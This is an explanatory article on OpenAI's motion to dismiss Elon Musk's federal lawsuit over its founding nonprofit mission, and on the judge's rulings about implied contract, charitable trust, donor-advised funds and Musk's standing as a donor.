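# OpenAI's Motion to Dismiss Elon Musk's Federal Lawsuit Over Its Founding Mission

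## OpenAI's founding promises and Musk's claims

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke its founding promises. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and a group of researchers. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. He alleged that they had agreed to run the laboratory as a charity that shared its technology, accepted his money on that basis, and then turned the laboratory into a $100 billion business. OpenAI responded with a motion to dismiss, a request to end claims at the outset on the ground that the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let part of the case continue, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

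Musk calls the promise the "founding agreement". His lawyers assembled it from a certificate of incorporation, a launch announcement, regulatory filings and several years of email, and no single signed document contains it. These sources differ a good deal in what they promise and whom they bind.

### What the founders put in writing

The certificate of incorporation has the most legal force because it creates the corporation and limits what it may do. OpenAI, Inc., the original nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation), filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the full text. Article Third limits the corporation to charitable or educational purposes. It says that the corporation's technology "will benefit the public", and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the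 public benefit when applicable" and "is not organized for the private gain of any person". (Open-sourcing technology means publishing it for anyone to use and change.) Article Fifth makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes and forbids any of its income or assets from going to directors, officers or other private persons.

The private-gain clause has no exceptions. The open-source clause is much weaker, since the corporation only "will seek to" publish, and only "when applicable". The certificate does not mention safety. It binds OpenAI, Inc., but it does not look much like a bargain with a donor, because only the incorporator, Jonathan Levy, signed it. Its wording could also change, since the bylaws let the directors vote on amendments in their capacity as the corporation's members. By April 2020 the stated purpose had become "to ensure that artificial general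 intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's public appeal against OpenAI's restructuring. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI also made statements to regulators. It wrote on the California form that it "wants to help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan to develop commercial products and intended to make its research freely available. These declarations of intent carry weight with the officials who supervise OpenAI as a charity, but they are not addressed to Musk.

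In its public launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI described itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The announcement is an exhibit to *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), from the suit Musk first brought in state court.

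Any promise made to Musk personally has to be found in the emails. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to him that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". On 24 June he sent a fuller proposal, in which safety "should be a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." This exchange is the closest the record comes to an offer and an acceptance, and it is the main source for the safety promise. But it took place more than five months before OpenAI, Inc. existed, and neither of the passages Musk quotes from it mentions open source.

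### The donations and the September 2017 emails

In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million. (Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, given only when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.) This included $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Musk had pleaded a higher figure, $44,811,795, in *Complaint* (2024), the first federal version of the suit. The judge's figure is the better one to use because she listed it among the undisputed facts and cited exhibits for it.

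Musk gave much of the money to OpenAI indirectly. Until the nonprofit had its own tax exemption, he gave through YC.org, a charity that acted as its sponsor. He then used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money while the donor advises where it should go. OpenAI later argued that giving through these intermediaries left him with no right to sue.

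By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than donations could supply. Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow", but insisted that OpenAI remain a philanthropic endeavor. On 20 September he lost patience and wrote that the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

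Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, that he too would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) lists a further $10,275,000 in donations from Musk after these assurances, plus the rent he paid.

This is probably the best evidence Musk has. The demand was specific, it came while the founders were weighing the very alternative he objected to, and money followed the replies. The weakness is in the replies themselves. Musk asked for a firm commitment and got enthusiasm, with nothing about how long it would last. (Brockman's private notes from that autumn, which came out only after Musk sued, make the assurances look worse.)

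### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 according to the court, or 21 February according to Musk, and agreed to keep donating and advising. He paid just under $10 million more, all for office space, with the last payment in September 2020.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling, which an OpenAI witness put "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in any returns above it. The term sheet warned investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the new company. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021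 and $10 billion in January 2023.

How much Musk knew of this, and when, mattered because the statute of limitations limits the time to sue. Altman sent him draft terms for the company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but on the day of the launch he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the asset transfer.

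In his first two complaints, Musk dated the breach to 2023. That March, OpenAI released its GPT-4 model without publishing its design. In November, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. Musk saw this as the end of the nonprofit's independent control.

The last change came in October 2025, after Musk had sued, when OpenAI formed OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received 26 percent of it and Microsoft received 27 percent. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, on conditions that included requiring the new company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

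### Three complaints in nine months

Musk filed the state suit in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. The first of its five claims was breach of contract. He alleged a founding agreement with two terms: OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and it would be open-source, subject only to safety considerations. He asked the court to order OpenAI to resume publishing its work and to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put the model outside Microsoft's license. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before any ruling on its merits.

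Musk's federal complaint of 5 August 2024 had fifteen counts. Fraud now came first, followed by claims under the federal racketeering statute, and contract had dropped to sixth. The earlier state suit had mostly portrayed Musk as the victim of a broken bargain, while the federal complaint portrayed him as the target of what he called Altman's "long con".

The amended complaint of 14 November 2024 contained 26 counts. It added Zilis and xAI, Musk's AI company, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. Many of the new counts alleged antitrust violations. The plaintiffs also named California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, as a defendant because he had not agreed to join them as a plaintiff.

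Musk first pleaded breach of charitable trust as a separate claim in Count XX of this version, his third complaint. The idea was already present in the state suit, where he based his fiduciary duty claim on a California fundraising statute that requires a charity to use contributions for the purposes it declared when it asked for them. He filed a second amended complaint in May 2025, and by January 2026 breach of charitable trust was the first claim against OpenAI that the judge had to consider.

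### How the same emails could create a duty

An express contract states its terms in words and requires an offer, an acceptance, and something of value given in exchange. On Musk's theory, Altman's June 2015 proposal was the offer, "Agree on all" was the acceptance, and the donations, the office lease and Musk's recruiting were the exchange. The terms are harder to establish. By November 2024, Musk and Zilis alleged eleven terms, up from two in the state suit, and drew them from the certificate, the California form, a 2018 draft of OpenAI's charter and emails up to March 2019. Because the terms come from so many sources over four years, the defendants can reply that nobody ever agreed to them as a whole.

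As a fallback, Musk pleaded an implied-in-fact contract, which is inferred from the parties' conduct. For this claim, the exact wording of the emails matters less than the context they give for that conduct. The claim rests on a pattern in which Musk funded OpenAI and recruited for it, OpenAI accepted his help, published its early models and kept saying it was a nonprofit, and each side knew how the other would interpret its actions.

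Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly kept at another's expense, and it does not require a contract. Under this theory, the emails show the condition on which Musk gave, and the wrong is keeping the benefit after abandoning that condition. The September 2017 exchange fits this theory well because Musk said explicitly that he would not fund a start-up for free. It also fits his fraud claim, but for that he would have to prove that Altman and Brockman did not mean what they wrote.

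A charitable trust is property given for a charitable purpose that its holder is legally bound to follow. California law requires property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person who gives the property) who intends to create the trust. It does not require a bargain, so it does not matter whether Altman ever "accepted" anything. The emails and the certificate become evidence of what the money was for, and the duty to use it for that purpose attaches to the money.

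A party to a contract can sue to enforce it, but the promise Musk alleged was hard to define. A charitable trust would impose a firmer duty, but Musk might not have standing, the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim to court. Because a charitable trust exists for the public, the attorney general traditionally enforces it, so Musk had to plead a reason he could sue too. He gave two: he was the settlor, and he had a special interest, meaning a stake beyond that of the general public, as a co-founder, former director and major donor.

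Musk's case is strongest as a narrow objection to moving nearly everything of value out of the charity. He did not need to show that OpenAI could have no for-profit arm at all, and the amended complaint concedes that there is "little concern" with one that raises money for a nonprofit. In the state suit he compared OpenAI to a rainforest charity that uses its donations to set up a logging company. His broader argument is hard to dismiss, even for someone with no sympathy for him. If such a transfer is lawful, he argued, a sensible founder will start as a charity, develop the product with tax-deductible gifts, and convert once it works.

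### What the judge had to assume

On a motion to dismiss, a federal judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. She does not hear witnesses or decide who is more believable. The judge therefore had to assume that Musk had given $44 million, regardless of what the records later showed, and that he had done so because he relied on what Altman and Brockman told him.

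The judge does not have to accept a complaint's legal conclusions, so Musk could not get past the motion just by calling the correspondence a "valid, enforceable, and binding" contract. He had to allege facts that made a breach plausible, and the rules require extra detail for fraud. The judge may also read the documents on which a complaint relies. Musk had filed the emails as exhibits, so if one did not mean what his lawyers said it meant, she could rely on the email itself.

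## OpenAI's case for dismissal

OpenAI argued that its founding mission was not a promise to Musk, and that he was not entitled to sue even if the company had strayed from it. It did not concede that it had abandoned the mission.

OpenAI first made this case in a motion to dismiss on 8 October 2024. OpenAI called Musk's account speculative and denied that the founders' 2015 correspondence was an enforceable agreement, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI files motion to dismiss Elon Musk lawsuit over ‘baseless’ claims*. Musk replaced his complaint five weeks later, so OpenAI had to file a new motion. On 29 November he asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct until trial and requires a strong early showing. OpenAI filed its opposition (docket entry 64) on 13 December, calling the request "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor" (Berg, 2024, *OpenAI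 Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit*). A second motion to dismiss (docket entry 103) followed in early 2025, and a motion for summary judgment on 17 October 2025.

The October 2025 motion is the fullest statement of OpenAI's position. The opposition brief and the second motion to dismiss have to be reconstructed from two orders in which the judge quotes some passages and responds to others. These are the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 4 March, and Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 1 May.

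### No definite promise

By the time of the second motion, both sides agreed that no single document was the contract. Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed a contract, and that if they did not, the parties' conduct had created an implied one. OpenAI had already answered part of this argument in December 2024, when it said there was no evidence that "Altman, Brockman, or OpenAI solicited his donations subject to these commitments".

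Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2024), argued in the injunction motion that the plaintiffs were likely to win or had at least raised serious questions. But four of the eight pieces of evidence the judge listed from Musk's side contain only Musk's own words. In April 2016, for example, he wrote that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." This is good evidence of why he gave money, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI promised him anything.

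OpenAI also argued in December 2024 that Musk had considered turning the laboratory into a business. OpenAI (2025) gave the details in counterclaims it filed against him on 9 April 2025. Around the time OpenAI was founded, Musk thought the nonprofit structure less than "optimal" and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it. In 2017 he demanded to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, with most of its shares and control of its board. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September that year, five days before Musk sent his ultimatum.

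This history makes it hard to believe that the founders had agreed in 2015 never to have a for-profit company. It does less damage to Musk's claim about September 2017, because someone can propose changing an arrangement, fail, and then insist on the original terms as a condition of giving more money. OpenAI was still pressing the point on 16 January 2026, when its post *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of quoting his wish for OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic" while leaving out his remarks about a "B-corp" or "C-corp".

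OpenAI has better evidence on open source. According to the counterclaims, Musk agreed in June 2015 to "an ongoing conversation" about which work to publish. In January 2016 Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, saying "it's totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed. After that exchange, Musk would struggle to claim that OpenAI had firmly promised to publish everything.

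OpenAI (2025) made a similar argument against the fraud claim in its October summary judgment motion. It said that Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure in September 2017, and the second-hand report of Brockman's support, were "at best, expressions of present feeling". A person can be enthusiastic about a structure in September and abandon it later without having lied. OpenAI had probably tried this argument in the second motion to dismiss too, since the judge's May order describes the statements as "actionable non-puffery". (Puffery is talk too vague for anyone to rely on.)

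OpenAI added that Musk had not relied on the assurances. It said that he testified to this at his deposition, in a passage redacted from the public copy, and that he had stopped "significant funding" in August 2017, a month before he received the assurances. Musk's complaint, however, lists more than $10 million in later donations. OpenAI also argued, in both the second motion to dismiss and the summary judgment motion, that he had sued too late.

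Musk gave up the implied contract claim on 9 October 2025, eight days before OpenAI filed for summary judgment, and pursued unjust enrichment instead. OpenAI replied that California law makes a plaintiff choose between suing for a wrong such as fraud and seeking the return of a benefit, and that Musk was trying to do both over the same conduct. Musk cited a case that let a plaintiff plead the two as alternatives. OpenAI said the case was about federal pleading rules and did not change California's underlying law.

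OpenAI also argued that nobody had expected Musk to be paid for his contributions. "An expectation of adherence to conditions is not an expectation of compensation", it wrote. This answers a claim for unpaid services, but it is less convincing against Musk's actual complaint that OpenAI kept his money after dropping the condition on which he gave it.

### A gift for general purposes

The charitable trust claim was harder for OpenAI to defeat because it does not require a bargain. In October 2025, OpenAI mainly argued that Musk had attached no specific purpose to his gifts. It relied on the Third Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes.

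OpenAI argued that Musk had donated to support its general purpose, not a specific one. If a donor gives a hospital money to build a children's ward, the hospital may not spend it on a car park, but a donor who sets no such condition relies on the hospital's general purpose of treating the sick. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with donor restrictions, and it said that Musk had access to the filings and never objected.

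Musk answered that the restrictions were in the "specific public objectives reflected in [OpenAI's] formation documents" and in the Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI replied that these objectives were its general purposes, which applied to every gift it received. By that argument, Musk had no more claim over the mission than OpenAI's other donors. Donors gave OpenAI about $133.2 million in total between 2016 and 2020. Musk's share was about 29 percent if he gave $38 million, the judge's later figure, or about a third if he gave the $44 million he alleged.

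This argument is persuasive for ordinary giving, since charities could not function if every donor could sue over the mission statement. But it is awkward for a charity that attracts support mainly through its public promises. The more fully OpenAI wrote its commitments into public documents, the easier it became to argue that it had not made them to any particular donor. Musk's September 2017 ultimatum was at least addressed to particular people and tied to his own money, though he was asking OpenAI to remain what it already said it was.

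### Money that had passed through other hands

OpenAI first argued in its October 2025 motion that Musk had not made the cash donations himself. It said he had given money to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and to YC.org while it was OpenAI's sponsor, and these organizations had then given to OpenAI. The funds had no legal duty to follow his advice, and he had received an immediate tax deduction in return for giving up control.

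OpenAI therefore argued that Musk had no legal interest left in the money by the time OpenAI received it, so nothing OpenAI did with it could injure him. It said that he also had no power to attach conditions to the later gifts, and that there was no evidence the funds or YC.org had attached any. It argued that if anyone had created a trust, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. OpenAI also said that no court had ever let a donor in Musk's position sue the charity at the end of such a chain of gifts.

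The argument seems to have come fairly late. In her March 2025 order, the judge described more than $44 million in donations from Musk as "undisputed". By 15 May OpenAI was calling them "indirect donations" in a letter to California's attorney general, and by October it was saying they were not his donations at all.

The argument also depends heavily on legal form. OpenAI treated the funds as its donors, although by its own account they had asked for nothing. It treated Musk as unconnected to the money, although he had threatened to cut it off. Still, Musk had chosen to give through the funds and had taken the tax benefits of doing so.

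Musk based his case partly on contributions other than cash, saying in the *First Amended Complaint* that his "money, advice, recruiting efforts and connections" had nurtured OpenAI in its infancy. OpenAI replied in October 2025 that a trust needs property, and that time, skill and reputation are not property. Musk had also given four Tesla cars. OpenAI said that even if these were a restricted gift, it had honored the restriction, because the cars went to the four employees Musk had named.

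### The attorney general's job

OpenAI had challenged Musk's standing by the time of the March 2025 order. In October it argued that he would lack standing even if he had donated directly to OpenAI, because the attorney general is generally responsible for enforcing a charity's purposes. Musk had claimed standing as the settlor and had also proposed three other grounds for it.

A California statute lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. OpenAI said the statute covers only charities incorporated in California, and OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. It added that Musk was not on the list anyway. He had left the board in 2018, and the attorney general had refused him permission to sue on the state's behalf.

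Musk also claimed a special interest. OpenAI said this required a reversionary interest, a right to get the property back if the charity misuses it. Musk had disclaimed any such right in his reply brief on the injunction, which let OpenAI argue that he had no stake left to protect. But claiming the right would have made his donations look like conditional gifts rather than a trust.

Musk's remaining argument relied on the California fundraising statute from his state suit, which holds a charity to its declared purposes. OpenAI argued that only the attorney general can enforce that duty. It also said the statute applies to appeals to the public, not to requests within a charity's own membership. Musk was a member of OpenAI, Inc. until February 2018, and OpenAI said it had not asked him for money after that.

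Musk gave his fullest reply about the attorneys general after Delaware's attorney general told the court that she was reviewing OpenAI's planned restructuring on the public's behalf. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that the suggestion her review was enough "misapprehends the issues at hand". He argued that Delaware could not protect him, Zilis or xAI, regulate Microsoft, or represent the interests behind federal law.

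That may be a fair answer on the antitrust claims, but it does not help much with the charitable trust claim, because the beneficiary of such a trust is the public, not Musk or his AI company. His lawyers' better argument about harm was again that tax-deductible gifts had paid for technology now in for-profit hands. But that harm falls on taxpayers and the public, whom an attorney general represents. In an April filing shortly before trial, OpenAI (2026) also pointed out that the only organization Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust was the charity itself.

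### What OpenAI said about its mission and safety

While disputing Musk's right to sue, OpenAI maintained in its April 2025 counterclaims that it "was, and has remained, committed to its mission". It said that the capped-profit company it created in 2019 was "bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission" and subject to the nonprofit board's control.

OpenAI defended the for-profit arm as a way of paying for the mission. It said in its counterclaims that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The founders other than Musk had estimated that building AGI would take $10 billion, and skilled researchers were becoming more expensive. OpenAI argued that if it could not raise enough money, companies with no charitable purpose would build AGI first. This is a serious argument, and Musk had made much of it himself in 2018, when he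 told staff that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. The need for money explains why OpenAI wanted investors, but it does not settle how much of the charity's property or control OpenAI could properly give up to get them.

OpenAI made its most detailed commitments in a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The letter answered a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations who wanted him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI called the mission its "North Star" and said that the nonprofit would control the planned public benefit corporation, with sole power to appoint its directors, power to remove them at any time, and a veto over changes to the mission. OpenAI also denied that the 2019 transfer had stripped the charity, saying that the nonprofit had received a stake in the for-profit company at fair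 market value, based on an independent valuation.

In the letter, OpenAI promised to keep humans in control of its models, "with safety as a top priority". It cited alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The letter set no safety standard that OpenAI could fail, and named no one outside the company to judge whether it had. OpenAI hardly mentioned safety in its October motion, where it was arguing about enforceability.

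OpenAI cited the 2018 Charter selectively. Both the counterclaims and the letter quote its mission statement and its line that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which supports the case for raising more money. The letter quotes nothing from the Charter's section on long-term safety. In the October motion, OpenAI instead cited the Charter to show that the commitments Musk relied on were general purposes, not conditions on his gifts.

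That motion also shows that the commitments could change, since it sets out both versions of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The 2015 version said the corporation would "seek to open source" its technology, but the 2020 version said only that it would "seek to distribute" it. Selling access to a closed model fits the new wording much better.

### Whether the two positions fit together

OpenAI's claims that it is bound by its mission and that Musk could not enforce that mission are consistent, because a charity can owe the public a duty that no individual member of the public can sue to enforce. OpenAI came close to making this argument in October 2025, when it cited a California decision under which all the assets of a charitable corporation are "impressed with a charitable trust" because of its declared purposes. On that view, OpenAI, Inc. was bound by its mission, but Musk had no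 trust of his own to enforce.

In court, OpenAI said that enforcement belonged to the attorney general, but its letter to him five months earlier was more guarded, which makes the position harder to accept. In the letter, OpenAI accepted only for the sake of argument that its assets were in a charitable trust, and it declined to discuss "the scope of your office's authority" or whether California or Delaware law applied. It neither conceded nor denied that he had authority. In October, it argued that California's main statute on such enforcement suits did not cover a Delaware charity. That statute also gives the attorney general a right to sue, so the argument would remove one of his means of enforcement, though he has others.

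In the letter, OpenAI said that even its employees' financial interests in the for-profit company were "all in furtherance of OpenAI's mission", because they helped it hire the people it needed. If anything that brings in money or talent serves the mission, it is difficult to say what would breach it. The planned public benefit corporation loosened the duty to the mission further, because its directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, while the capped-profit company had put it ahead of profit. OpenAI's answer was that the nonprofit could replace those directors.

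Under OpenAI's reasoning, almost nobody except the nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general could ask a court to decide whether OpenAI had kept its commitment, so enforcement depended on whether they chose to act.

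## How the judge ruled on contract, trust and standing

Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor, rejecting the argument that only OpenAI's board and the attorneys general could enforce its commitments. She dismissed many of his claims, however, over four orders issued in March, May and August 2025 and January 2026. After the last order, four claims against OpenAI remained for the first trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud, and constructive fraud, which means misleading someone to whom one owes a duty of loyalty. She had postponed the antitrust claims to a later phase.

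### The contract claims

OpenAI denied that the founders' emails amounted to a binding promise. The judge called the question "debatable" in the March order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She found no contract or gift document with terms and conditions. But she rejected OpenAI's statement that no evidence linked the founders' commitments to Musk's donations, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit when he seemed upset. She also cited, against Musk, evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

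In May, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express contract claim and did not let Musk plead it again. She took only a few sentences to reject his argument that the emails together formed a contract, and she did not say what was missing. The missing element was most likely a point at which both sides agreed to all of his terms.

The judge let the implied-in-fact contract claim continue. She found that Musk had alleged conduct that showed an agreement, as the claim required, and had also alleged that he kept his side of it, that OpenAI did not, and that he suffered harm.

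Musk had added a claim for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other party of a contract's benefits. The judge dismissed it because it relied on the same conduct as the implied contract claim, but she allowed him to amend it. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) rewrote only this claim and the racketeering claims, and the judge dismissed them all on 12 August. According to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025), she found that the covenant claim still duplicated the contract claim, and that the 2015 and 2017 communications with Musk did not show that OpenAI operated as a fraudulent enterprise. She did not allow the plaintiffs to amend these claims again, and she let OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk proceed, as The American Bazaar reported.

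The implied contract claim survived all of this, but Musk gave it up in October 2025 after the judge required him to choose between it and unjust enrichment. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she treated unjust enrichment as a "quasi-contract" claim, in which a court imposes an obligation so that nobody keeps a benefit unfairly. She said Musk's version still depended on an implied agreement that OpenAI had failed to keep, while his fraud claim depended on what Altman and Brockman had told him. She therefore rejected OpenAI's objection that he was suing twice over the same conduct. She also rejected its argument that Musk had never expected to be paid, because the requirement to expect payment applies to people who provide services.

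Because Musk no longer alleged a contract, he lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with one. He also lost his unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because he had not shown that he gave it anything directly. But the judge kept the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. She relied partly on a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had just learned of Altman's commercial plans. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plans, and could not imagine that the donors had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is better evidence of how an informed outsider understood the donations than of a promise to Musk, because Scott was guessing at what the donors believed.

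### Whether Musk's gifts created a trust

In March 2025 the judge called Musk's chance of proving a contract or a charitable trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for a preliminary injunction. By January 2026 the question had narrowed to whether Musk had donated for a specific purpose, which creates a trust under the Third Restatement of Trusts, or for OpenAI's general purposes, which does not.

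Musk answered that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found a genuine dispute about whether he had set those terms, so the question had to go to trial. She cited Musk's own deposition as evidence of them. A plaintiff's testimony can be enough to create a dispute at summary judgment, but it is not strong proof of what he and the founders understood years earlier.

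OpenAI's stronger objection was that these terms only described what it already was. The judge cited a Restatement example in which a gift to a hospital or university "to support medical research" creates a trust. She reasoned that research is already part of what a research hospital does, so a condition can match a charity's mission and still be specific.

The comparison is inexact because a gift for medical research restricts only how the hospital spends that money. Musk's alleged terms covered the form of the whole organization, so honoring them would have limited what OpenAI did with everyone's gifts. Musk had argued that the rule about general gifts applies to public donors and not to a charity's founders. The judge called this "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

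Neither of Musk's two terms was about safety. The judge mentioned the founders' 2015 agreement on safety when setting out the facts, but Musk did not present it as a condition of his gifts. Even if Musk had won the trust claim completely, the court would therefore have ruled on OpenAI's corporate form and openness, not on how carefully it built or tested its models. The open-source term could even conflict with safety if a model was dangerous to release, and Musk had made an exception for that case in his state suit.

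### Musk's standing as a donor

OpenAI argued that enforcing a charitable trust was the attorney general's job. The judge first rejected this argument in footnote 11 of the March order. Musk had not been affiliated with OpenAI for years, she wrote, so any standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She noted that the Second and Third Restatements of Trusts differ on the point and that some California authorities follow the Third. Given "the modern trend in that direction", she found his standing as a settlor sufficient "for purposes of this motion". In May she declined to dismiss the charitable trust claim, citing only the footnote.

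She gave her full reasoning in January, when OpenAI raised the issue again. Under the Second Restatement, published in 1959, the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest could sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the settlor could not. The Third Restatement reversed this in 2012, adding the settlor to the people who may sue because, according to a comment, a settlor has a special interest in seeing the trust's purposes carried out.

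The judge then had to show that California law had moved the same way. She began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964), in which the California Supreme Court let three trustees sue to stop their own college from breaching a charitable trust. The court reasoned that nothing prevented private parties from "supplementing the Attorney General's power". Traynor added that donors who direct their contributions to certain purposes have an interest in the trust. This helps Musk, but the court did not need to decide what donors could do, because the plaintiffs were trustees. The court also wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", and it was reassured that trustees are few and are responsible for running the charity. Donors can be numerous, and Musk no longer had any such responsibility.

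*L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 decision of a California appeals court, is closer to Musk's case. A donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the condition that the money would go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the donor's terms. The donor sued, alleging that UCLA had not filled the post with a qualified person, and the court held that the attorney general's power did not prevent the donor from enforcing the conditions of its gift. OpenAI argued that the case was different because the donor there had a right to get the money back, but the judge pointed out that the money would have gone to another school.

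She was right about that, but another difference is that the UCLA donor had set out its conditions, and what would happen if UCLA broke them, as part of the gift, while Musk relied on emails and his own testimony. *L.B. Research* therefore supports a donor's right to enforce conditions better than it supports Musk's claim that he had set any.

OpenAI replied that California courts had not adopted the Third Restatement's rule on settlors. The judge said this argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law", which seems too strong. In one of the decisions she quoted, the appeals court said that the Third Restatement "updated" the relevant provision, but in another the court said only that courts "may look to" it "for guidance". Still, her conclusion is a reasonable reading of where California law was heading. She also found that Musk had a special interest because he had kept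 a right to advise on his gifts and had some evidence that they came with conditions.

The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that California's statute on charitable trust suits did not apply to a Delaware corporation. OpenAI had its main office in California, built up its charitable assets there, and allegedly breached its duties there. The ruling could matter to people other than Musk because it kept the statute available to California's attorney general.

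### Gifts through donor-advised funds

OpenAI separately argued that Musk lacked standing under the US Constitution, which requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered an injury of their own. It said Musk had given up his interest in the money when he gave it to donor-advised funds and to YC.org. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert had put money into a donor-advised fund and sued over its fees, which he said left less for him to direct to charity. He lost because he had kept a right to advise on investments and donations, but not on fees.

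The judge found three differences. First, Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the fund that had held it. Second, he relied on an advisory right that he had kept and used, and nobody had identified an instance in which a fund or YC.org failed to pass on his money as directed. Third, the trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B. Research* as a case about a restricted gift, which is what Musk said he had made. The judge in Musk's case added that OpenAI's position would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts, presumably because so many donors now give through intermediaries.

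These are good reasons for letting Musk sue, but they leave a gap in his case. His agreements with the funds described his contributions to them as "unconditional and irrevocable". The judge did not explain how a condition Musk had discussed with Altman and Brockman came to bind a gift from Vanguard or Fidelity.

### The claims Musk had no right to bring

Musk did much worse when he tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf. He and Zilis alleged that its directors had engaged in self-dealing, meaning transactions in which they had a personal financial interest. California law allows the attorney general to bring this claim. The charity, a member acting in its name, a director, an officer, or someone the attorney general has authorized can also bring it, but only if the attorney general is joined in the case. Musk and Zilis had once been members, but the judge held in March that past membership was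 not enough. In May, she dismissed for the same reason their claims that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to OpenAI.

Musk could therefore sue over his own gifts but not over how the directors ran the charity. This division is awkward for anyone worried about OpenAI's mission, because most decisions about safety or control have little connection to one donor's money.

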